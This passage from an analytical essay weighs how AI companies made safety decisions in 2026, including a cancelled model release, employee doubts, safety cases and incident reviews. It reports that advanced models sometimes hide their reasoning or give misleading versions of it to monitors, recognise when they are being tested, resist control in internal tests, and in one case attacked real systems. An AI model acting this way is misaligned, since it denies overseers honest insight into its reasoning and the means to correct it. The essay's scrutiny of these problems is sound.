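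Well-informed companies can also reach different conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its August pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Their models and safeguards differed, so both companies may have been right. But it would be hard to attribute their different decisions to one company's staff not having heard of the risks.

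### Doubts without a test result

Two months after the cancellation, many employees of both companies seemed to have much broader doubts. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates say that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

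Several employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety, or that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. If executives have lost touch, they are the people who most need teaching. But teaching may not help much if they are choosing profits over safety, because they would already understand the risk and have decided to accept it.

The article is weaker evidence about how common these views are. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many work on the models in question. Executives may also know things their staff don't, such as which safeguards the company is about to add.

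The article also doesn't describe a company overruling its staff, since the models the staff worry about are still unreleased. OpenAI replied that it has new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security. Its spokesperson added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Companies can use unreleased models for their own research, and several of this year's incidents involved models that the public couldn't yet use, so counting cancelled releases would miss part of the risk.

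The doubts that Mills describes are harder to act on than those about GPT-6.1 Astra, which visibly failed a test. Her sources say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Such a model might pass the test and still worry the researchers who work with it, who would then have no bad score to show a manager. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists a model's awareness that it is being tested as one of the problems for such measurements. When tests are less reliable, decisions depend more on whether managers trust their researchers' judgement.

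One way to deal with this is to make the company prove that it is safe to continue, instead of making researchers prove that it isn't. On the day the cancellation became public, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any large training run that uses trial and error. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants, though OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration. If companies adopt it, their developers will need to learn to write and criticise such arguments, and a course teaching those skills could have much more effect than it would without the requirement.

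### What the public record leaves out

These episodes don't show that education matters little, even though specialists at Google and Anthropic made mistakes and it was a test that stopped the release at OpenAI. Incidents become public when something goes wrong, and one misconfiguration led to two long reports and an outside investigation. If an engineer remembers her training and closes a connection before a test, there is no incident and nobody writes about it, however often this happens.

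A cancelled model release is news because it is rare, but outsiders seldom hear when a company releases a model after a researcher objected. Companies choose most of what they disclose, and they have reasons to describe their decisions as responsible.

None of the episodes has a counterfactual either. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra if its researchers had known less about deception in AI models, or if the summer's incidents hadn't happened, because the decision can't be repeated under different conditions.

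Crediting the test instead of the people can also be misleading, because somebody had to invent it and persuade the company to use it. A researcher might have taken a course five years ago, spent a year arguing that models should have to report their actions honestly, and got a test added to the release process. The course would then deserve some credit for the cancelled release, even if nobody involved in the decision was thinking about the course. But a test can also follow an accident, as when Anthropic added one with a misconfigured hacking exercise after its models had attacked real systems.

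The order of events could help separate these explanations. For each safety rule, a company could record who proposed it, when, and how that person had learned of the risk. METR is in a good position to ask about Anthropic's tests because its agreement lets employees share confidential information with its investigators. This access lasts eight weeks at first and can be extended if both sides agree. METR could find out whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had suggested checking the connections before the incidents, and what happened to the suggestion.
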